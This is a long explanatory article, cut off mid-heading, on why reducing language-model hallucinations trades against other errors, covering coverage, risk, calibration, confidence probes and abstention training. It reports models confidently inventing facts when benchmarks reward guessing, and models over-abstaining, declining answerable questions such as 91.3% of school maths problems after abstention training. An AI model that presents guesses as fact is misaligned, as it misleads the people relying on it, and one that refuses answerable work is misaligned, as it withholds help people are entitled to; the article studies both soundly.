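# Limitations of hallucination mitigation methods: why reducing one error type can increase another

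## The errors a model can make, and how they are counted

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. A model's prose is equally fluent whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, so its errors are easy to miss. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Developers have many ways to make hallucinations rarer, such as training a model to admit ignorance or giving it documents to answer from. But almost every method has a drawback, often an increase in another kind of error. For example, a model that invents fewer birthdays will usually also withhold some that it would have gotten right.

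Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. They asked three times and got three wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer instead of replying "I don't know": "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

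### False to the source, false about the world

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common terms "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source neither supports nor refutes. In its examples, a model summarises an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If the summary says the FDA rejected the vaccine, the hallucination is intrinsic, and a reader needs only the article to catch it. If the summary adds that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, the addition is extrinsic, and a reader has to check it elsewhere. Many questions come with no source, so their answers can only be judged on whether they are true, which the invented birthdays were not.

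An answer can be true but unfaithful to its source. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model replies "Paris", the model has made an error, because the user asked about the document. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls this a faithfulness hallucination, as opposed to a factuality hallucination, which is a claim that is false regardless of what the source says.

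A model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest host. This answer is out of date, and therefore false, but it agrees with the training data. It counts as a hallucination under the broader definition above, but not under that of Bang and colleagues, who compare answers only with the training data and the prompt.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, instead count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess does not qualify. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. This matters when choosing a model, because a good score on faithfulness to documents is little evidence of how often the model invents facts when it has no document.

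### Three outcomes and two mistakes

When a question has one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports these rates for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its accuracy was two points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

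A model can err by answering when it should have abstained, or by abstaining when it would have been right, which is called over-abstention. These counts exclude safety refusals, where a model declines a request because it is harmful. *MARO* (2026), a comparison of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, contains a clear case of each error. The test had 90 answerable questions and ten unanswerable ones. One system declined all ten unanswerable questions, but in each run it also declined 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. Another never cleanly declined any question. On the unanswerable ones, it mostly acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information, a kind of reply that is hard to classify when the only options are "answered" and "abstained".

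How the two systems compare depends on which questions go into the average. The system that never declined led by 0.141 points on the 90 answerable questions, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Adding the ten unanswerable questions cut the lead to 0.060, and the interval then included zero.

Over-abstention is also hard to count, because when a model abstains, there is no answer to show whether it would have been correct. The maker of a test can establish in advance whether a question has an answer, as Bang and colleagues do when they ask about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also labels in advance whether the model should abstain on each question. It then measures recall (the share of questions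 labelled for abstention on which the model abstains) and precision (the share of the model's abstentions that are on those questions).

Under labels like these, declining an answerable question counts as an error even when the model would have answered it wrong. On one part of HalluLens, Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and got 27% of the rest wrong. Some of those abstentions surely prevented errors, but the 57% figure doesn't show how many.

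Besides reducing correct answers, mitigation can make a model slower or more expensive to use. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. With GPT-5 on SimpleQA, their scores imply that the check cut wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, and correct ones from 49% to 42%. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

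Making fewer claims can raise the share of a model's claims that are supported, but long answers can then lose detail. Bang and colleagues therefore also measure how many supported claims an answer contains, against a target of 32. On their long-answer test, Claude-3-haiku scored higher than Llama-3.1-405B on the share of claims supported (65% to 57%) but lower on the amount of supported content (59% to 74%).

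Retraining can also unintentionally damage a model's other behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that training models to answer more accurately often weakened their internal signals of confidence, which a system may need to select which answers to withhold.

### Four measures

Suppose a model faces N questions, gets C right, gets W wrong and abstains on the rest. Four measures follow.

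- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers: (C + W) / N.
- Risk is the share of its answers that are wrong: W / (C + W).
- Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly: C / N. An abstention counts as a failure.
- The wrong-answer share is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly: W / N.

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Accuracy equals coverage × (1 − risk), and the share of all questions answered wrongly equals coverage × risk. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a coverage of 48% and a risk of 54% (26/48), while o4-mini has a coverage of 99% and a risk of 76%. The newer model declines to answer far more often, but more than half of the answers it gives are still wrong.

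Published papers use "hallucination rate" for several of these quantities. OpenAI's post uses it for the wrong-answer share, HalluLens for risk, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis for a rate with yet another denominator. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses it for answering when the model should have abstained, and counts correct abstentions toward accuracy. One test in that paper has 100 questions without any supporting text, and the only correct reply to each is to abstain, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. The test does measure whether a system abstains on command, but its "accuracy" is not the usual share of questions answered correctly.

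### What an abstention is worth

Zhang and colleagues give an example that shows how far these measures can pull apart. A cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. A bold model answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over 10,000 questions the counts are these:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong | 5 | 800 |
| Withheld | 9,500 | 2,000 |
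| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong-answer share | 0.05% | 8% |

The cautious model has the lower wrong-answer share and the bold one has the higher accuracy, but neither figure shows which model abstains better. The bold model might also reach 99% if it gave only the 5% of answers in which it was most confident. To judge the bold model's abstentions, we would need to know how many of the 2,000 answers it withheld would have been right. If none would have been, every abstention avoided an error. If 1,800 would have been, the withheld answers were as accurate as the ones it gave, and it chose which to withhold no better than chance.

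Ranking models by a single score implicitly assigns a value to abstentions. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, accuracy gives an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer. Ranking by the share of wrong answers is equivalent to giving an abstention 1, the same as a correct answer. Some papers subtract the share of wrong answers from accuracy, which is equivalent to giving an abstention 0.5.

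If an abstention is worth v times as much as a correct answer, the cautious model scores 4.95 + 95v per 100 questions and the bold one scores 72 + 20v. They tie when v is about 0.89, so the cautious model is better only for someone who values an abstention at nearly nine-tenths of a correct answer or more, presumably because a wrong answer would do serious harm. For OpenAI's two models, the same calculation gives a tie at about 0.04, so almost anybody should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

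Looking at risk alone avoids the choice of v but ignores coverage. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 9,999 has a risk of zero. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to track overall accuracy together with accuracy on the attempted questions, which is 1 − risk.

### Withholding answers at random

If a coin toss decided whether to show each of o4-mini's answers on SimpleQA, on average 12% of the questions would get a correct answer, 37.5% would get a wrong one, and the rest would get none. The share of questions answered wrongly would halve, even though the choice of which answers to withhold was no better than chance. Risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, would still be 76%, because the coin toss removes right and wrong answers in proportion.

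Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, show how to rule out the possibility that a model abstains at random. They trained several versions of one model on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The version with no penalty almost never abstained, so its results could be used to estimate how often the others' withheld answers would have been right. It solved 88.5% of all the problems, and would have solved about the same share of the problems the other versions withheld if they had abstained at random. But it solved only 33.6% of the 154 problems that the most mildly penalised version mostly declined.

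The model clearly abstained on the hard problems. It also over-abstained a fair amount, since the unpenalised version of the model could solve a third of the problems left unanswered.

Under the heaviest penalty the model withheld 878 of 2,538 problems, and the sibling solved 75.2% of them. Part of that rise is arithmetic. As the model withholds more of the test, the sibling's score on the withheld problems must approach its full-test score of 88.5%, however well the model chooses what to withhold. A small gap between the two scores at high abstention is therefore weak evidence that the model chooses at random. But the 75.2% is good evidence that the model gave up many correct answers by abstaining.

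### The risk-coverage curve

Measuring coverage and risk separately and plotting one against the other avoids these difficulties. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) did this for image classifiers, and the method also applies to language models. Each answer gets a confidence score, and the system releases only answers that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step increases coverage, and the risk at each level of coverage forms a curve. At full coverage, the risk is the model's ordinary error rate. If confidence scores tend to be higher for correct answers, risk falls as coverage shrinks, whereas withholding answers at random gives a flat line.

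On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network mislabelled about 6.5% of the images when it labelled all of them. When it labelled only 93% of them (its coverage), 3.8% of those labels were wrong (its risk). At 79% coverage, the risk was 0.9%. The network and the confidence score stayed the same throughout, so these results are points on a single risk-coverage curve. The user can lower the risk by leaving more images unlabelled, and can reverse this at any time.

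On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network at 60% coverage. The first score, the highest probability the network gave to any class, left a 10% error rate. The second, which measured how much the output varied when the network was run repeatedly with random parts removed, left more than 20%. With the same labels and the same number of answers withheld, the better score halved the errors. It shifted the curve, which a user cannot do by changing the threshold.

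Zhang and colleagues observe that, at a fixed coverage, risk can fall only if the model produces fewer wrong answers or the system gets better at choosing which answers to withhold. If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how many questions the user needs answered. A model that has learned to abstain during training has no threshold to adjust, so it appears on the plot as a single point. Zhang and colleagues compare such a point with another method's curve at the same coverage, which they call matched coverage. For the cautious and bold models, this would mean letting the bold one give only its most confident 5% of answers and checking whether more than 1% of those were wrong.

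## Choosing when the model should answer

Whether a model should answer when it is unsure depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could do more. Anyone who can estimate that harm numerically, even roughly, can calculate how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it.

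### The break-even chance

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. The penalty L is then the number of correct answers that someone would give up to avoid one wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it scores on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if p is greater than L(1 − p). That is the same as

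p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

The table applies this to four penalties, and to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of the 80% answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

(In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75. Their own formula gives 3, which is the figure in their 2026 paper.)

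The rule goes back to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which covers pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a version with a separate cost for each outcome, which helps when abstaining isn't free. The largest acceptable chance of error is how much more abstaining costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs 3, and each abstention costs 0.5 because it sends a customer to a human agent. The largest acceptable chance of error is then (0.5 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.375. This lowers the confidence the model needs to answer to 0.625, from 0.75 when abstaining is free.

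A penalty of L for errors leads to the same decisions as a credit of t for abstentions with no penalty for errors. The credit t is therefore the same as the value v in the comparison of the cautious and bold models above. Those models tie at v = 0.89, which corresponds to a penalty of about 8.4.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy sets L to zero, so the threshold is also zero. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can guess a date at random and be right about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" is always marked wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test marks every reply right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer.

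"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing errors. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the versions that guess.

With a penalty of 1, o4-mini's score on SimpleQA falls from 24 to −51, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's falls from 22 to −4. A program that always abstained would score zero, so a user who applies that penalty to wrong answers would do better to ignore both models on questions like these, unless there is a way to pick out their better answers. A test can also state its penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. A later section describes an experiment that did this with four models.

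### Calibration and discrimination

To apply Chow's rule exactly, a system would need the true probability that each answer is right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that nobody has this in practice. A system has only a confidence score, which might be a percentage the model generates, the probability it assigned to its own words, or the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer.

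A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the success rate on average, so that 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are right. It discriminates well if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for scores assigned at random and 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

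Yona and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the model answers every question under Chow's rule, and on 100 questions it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 20. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, it answers none and scores 0. If its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the same model would score 60 under either penalty.

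*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a model whose confidence scores are all far too high but are always higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If correct answers get 0.99 and wrong ones get 0.95, a threshold of 0.75 blocks nothing, while a threshold of 0.97 blocks every error.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. Someone with a set of graded answers can move the threshold or rescale the confidence scores to match the success rates in the set. But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC.

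Without that check, a threshold can leave a model with a lower score than if it never answered. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to the option they select. One of them, Solar Decide, assigned a probability of at least 0.90 to 1,017 answers, of which 110 were wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and an abstention scores 0, the right threshold is 0.9, but releasing those answers would score 907 − 990 = −83. Another model, JEV 1.13, assigned at least 0.90 to 877 answers, of which 15 were wrong, for a score of 862 − 135 = 727.

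A low calibration error does not guarantee usefulness either. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, that estimated the chance of an uncommon kind of error involving time-dependent facts. Their average calibration error was below 0.02, but their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, so they were little help in deciding which answers to withhold.

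### How many correct answers the rule costs

Chow's rule withholds some correct answers even when the probabilities are exact. An answer right at the threshold t has probability t of being correct. A penalty of 9 sets t at 0.9, so about nine in ten of the answers withheld just below the threshold are correct. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) shows that as the rule becomes stricter, errors fall with diminishing returns. How quickly the returns diminish depends on discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

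Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the tradeoff between avoiding errors and withholding correct answers. They created 25,000 imaginary answers, 18,750 correct and 6,250 wrong, and gave each a random confidence score. Scores for correct answers came from a distribution that leans high (Beta(1.8, 1.0), with an average of 0.64), and scores for wrong answers from one that leans low (Beta(1.0, 1.3), with an average of 0.43). They chose these distributions, which overlap a good deal, to resemble scores that other researchers had measured on real models.

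Next they rescaled the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that poor calibration couldn't explain the result. The AUROC was 0.71. Finally, they raised a threshold from 0 to 1 and counted the correct and wrong answers that remained at each step.

Reducing wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The threshold blocked 5,000 wrong answers and about 9,750 correct ones, or nearly two correct answers for every wrong one.

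The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. The model still gives about 9,000 correct answers and 1,250 wrong ones, so its risk, the share of its given answers that are wrong, is 12%. With the same two distributions, lowering the risk to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers.

Yona and colleagues also give the loss for better confidence scores. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

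| AUROC | Correct answers withheld to reach the 5% target | Questions still answered correctly | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 54% | about 8% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 71% | under 7% |

Whether a loss of 52% is an argument against abstaining depends on the penalty. The next table applies Chow's rule to the simulated answers at an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues don't report these figures, which follow from their two distributions.

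| Penalty L | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Score per 100 questions, answering everything | Score per 100 questions, using the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 0 | 23 |
| 9 | 89% | 97% | −150 | 2 |

Abstention hardly matters with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, it prevents a very low score, but the model then answers few questions and is barely more useful than no model. Perfect discrimination would score 75 in every row, so any shortfall from 75 is due to the overlap between the two distributions. Yona and colleagues propose letting the model hedge doubtful answers, which would recover some of the shortfall and is covered in a later section.

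### What a simulation can show

The simulation shows that good calibration alone isn't enough to avoid a large loss of correct answers. It doesn't measure the loss for any actual model, and the 52% figure depends on how the simulation was set up.

The share of correct answers lost depends partly on the starting error rate. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong to begin with, meeting the 5% target with the same distributions would have meant withholding about 20% of the correct answers.

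The shape of the distributions also matters, because very different confidence scores can have the same AUROC. For example, when a quarter of the answers are wrong, a system can never get its risk below 16% if its score identifies 42% of the errors with certainty and ranks everything else at random. If the score instead identifies 42% of the correct answers with certainty and ranks everything else at random, the system can answer 31% of all questions without an error. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve instead of relying on AUROC.

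Results from real models can differ considerably from the simulation. Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, a score based on how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, to withhold the least confident answers of three open models on three sets of factual questions. On average, about 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with only about a third in the simulation. But the real models made many more errors to start with, and the filter was less strict. It let through about 56% of the answers on average, and 31% of those were still wrong. Removing the first errors withholds few correct answers, while removing most of the rest, as in the simulation, withholds many more.

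### How well current scores discriminate

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from the literature to show that 0.71 is realistic. They concluded from three sources that values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues (2025) reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies, a task that Yona and colleagues consider closest to questions about obscure facts.

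Three sources are weak evidence for a general range, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are now old. But newer models do not clearly exceed that range. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence separated their right and wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77 and GPT-5.4 0.65. The newer Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6, at 0.79.

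### Could better probes end the trade-off?

Some researchers think a model's internal activity contains a clearer signal of truth than present methods extract. If they are right, better probes could recover many of the lost answers. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a body of research that consistently finds an "expression gap", meaning that models encode information that doesn't appear in their answers.

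*Masked by Consensus* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about its errors that is specific to what that model has learned. On factual questions, probes that used a model's own activity predicted its errors better than probes that used another model's. If the probes had only learned which questions are hard, the other model's activity should have worked just as well.

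Yona and colleagues accept that looking for such a signal is worthwhile and may ease the trade-off, but they doubt it can eliminate the trade-off, because that would require a representation of truth that works for every obscure fact. They note that probes trained on one set of questions often fail on another, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an attempt to train models to report their own misbehavior, which worked for deliberate safety violations but not for hallucinations.

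I think this reply demands more than abstention needs.

A system can decline a question about an unknown birthday without recognising truth in general, because it only has to detect that the model never learned the date. This is less likely to work for falsehoods that the model learned from its training text, since these may be indistinguishable from knowledge inside the model.

The evidence on whether probes carry over to new questions has also shifted a little. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop probes from relying on superficial cues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to judge whether the added word was correct. Each word followed correct and wrong answers equally often, so the probe could not make this judgment from length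 and style alone.

They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on three small models. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. For one of the models, Gemma-2-2b-it, a conventional probe fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, while the new kind fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Some signal therefore carries over to PopQA, but in these models it is weak on obscure facts, where abstention matters most. Part of the weakness may come from the grading, which counted the models' frequent requests for clarification on PopQA as errors.

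Adding even an imperfect probe can help. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With scores based only on the variation between answers, the system had to withhold nearly every answer to get the risk down to 15%. Combining those scores with a probe let it reach that level while still answering a useful share of the questions. The benefit was least reliable on the hardest question set, where the model was often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate.

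### Testing the argument against higher scores

Yona and colleagues write that an AUROC of 0.95 is far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge. Some 2026 results look like counterexamples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with methods based on repeated sampling, over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.367 higher in every combination, with a median difference of 0.453. Since the sampling methods were close to chance, the probes' AUROC was roughly 0.9 or higher.

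*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust many scores of this size. Of the six hallucination-detection datasets it examines, four place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. A probe that does equally well there may have learned only how hallucinated answers are phrased. On TruthfulQA, also one of the four, wording alone reached 0.69, so it explains less of a high score.

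Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the two best probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, where the wording comparison does no better than chance. That is above the range given by Yona and colleagues, though the test portion had only about 100 answers. All 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but this is weak evidence about errors of memory because RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents.

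The strongest evidence against the range comes from medical multiple-choice questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, JEV 1.13 had an AUROC of 0.901 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions 0.895, on almost 1,300 questions each. If JEV 1.13 answered only when its confidence was at least 0.90, it would answer 69% of the questions and get 1.7% of those wrong, while losing less than a third of its correct answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, but on only 108 trials.

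These results show that 0.85 can be exceeded, but they don't show that the trade-off is over. They are still below 0.95, and a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options. Recalling an obscure fact without options is harder, and the probes that Bhandari and colleagues tried on PopQA did much worse, although on far smaller models. For now, anyone who sets a strict error target for open questions about obscure facts should expect to lose many correct answers.

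The medical trials also included gpt-5.5, which made no errors. Its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to separate from the right ones. When a model answers every question correctly, there is no trade-off between giving wrong answers and withholding correct ones, however poor its confidence scores may be.

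## Training a model to say it does not know

A confidence threshold filters a model's answers after it has written them. Developers can instead train the model to say "I don't know" itself, either by fine-tuning it on examples of when to decline or by letting it attempt questions and rewarding it for abstaining rather than answering wrongly.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

The labelling method goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023). A developer asks a model many questions with known answers, notes which ones it gets wrong, and then trains it further on the same questions. Each training example gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, the model learns to decline to answer.

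These labels describe the model as it was when the developer asked the questions, but training then changes the model. If the model learns a fact along the way, its label still marks the fact as unknown. Anyone who later updates the model has to collect the labels again, which takes a lot of computation. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) sampled 256 answers to every training question and used the label "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong.

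Training on such labels can also teach a model to abstain far too broadly. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and a second model grades the attempts. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The developer doesn't need to label what the model knows, because the scores apply to the model's current attempts.

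The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question. If abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one, abstentions become more common on questions the model otherwise gets wrong and rarer on questions it otherwise gets right. With a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, abstaining never scores higher than a wrong answer, and abstentions soon disappeared in Wei and colleagues' runs.

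The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from these results.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

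TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and hardly any correct ones. R-Tuning also gave far fewer wrong answers, but the share of its attempted answers that were wrong didn't fall. Its abstentions may still have been better than chance. Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone made the model worse, with 75% of its answers wrong, and the abstentions may have only offset that damage.

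Wei and colleagues also tried adding the labels to TruthRL, by rewarding abstention on questions that the original model had never answered correctly. With retrieved documents, the average score (accuracy minus the share of wrong answers) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels, which were not updated as the model's knowledge changed.

### Better answers or better abstentions

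Abstention training changes both which questions a model answers and how well it answers them. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula for the risk r at coverage c:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. G_ans measures improvement in answering. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, with this difference divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the trained model abstains. It is, of the questions the trained model declined to answer, the share that the original model would have got wrong.

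Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. It then abstains on 30, of which it would have got 24 wrong, and its other answers stay the same. That leaves 16 wrong answers out of 70, a risk of 22.9%, and 6 correct answers are lost. In the formula, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 24/30, or 0.8:

0.4/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8 = 0.571 − 0.343 = 0.229.

If all 30 abstentions had replaced wrong answers, 10 of the 70 answers would still be wrong, or 14.3%. If the abstentions stayed the same but training corrected 7 of the 16 remaining errors, 9 of the 70 answers would be wrong, or 12.9%. Someone who looked only at the risk, meaning the share of answers that are wrong, might attribute the improvement in the second case to better abstention.

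### Comparison at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The models had no documents to consult. For each of the nine pairs of model and question set, they trained versions with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a later reinforcement-learning method. They then compared each trained version with the original model, using a confidence threshold on the original to match the trained version's coverage.

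On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer. The figure was 84.6% for answers withheld by the semantic-entropy filter described earlier, applied to the original model, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL did much better than a filter using a weaker score, the average probability of the words in the answer, for which the figure was 59.5%.

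TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its answers. G_ans was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.1 percentage points.

This suggested a simpler method, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model only to answer correctly, then used an external confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. The table gives the average risk over the nine settings. Each column compares methods at the same coverage.

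| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Original model, probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

At the same coverage, R-Tuning and UCPO had a higher average risk than the model without abstention training when it used a good confidence score. For these models and questions, a developer would have done better to skip the abstention training and set a threshold on that score.

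The results for TAPS and TruthRL are closer. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, which gives 27 comparisons. TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of them, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. The better argument for TAPS is that users can change the coverage at any time by moving the threshold.

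A user can also apply a threshold to TruthRL's answers, but this can only lower its coverage, because the model gives no answer when it abstains. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, TruthRL with a threshold sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage.

The accuracy training in TAPS raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but damaged the models' own confidence signals, such as semantic entropy. The damage was large mainly for Llama and modest in most cases for the two Qwen models. Probes were less affected because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore refit and retest its confidence score.

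All three models are small by current standards, so these results may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Can the reward control how often a model answers?

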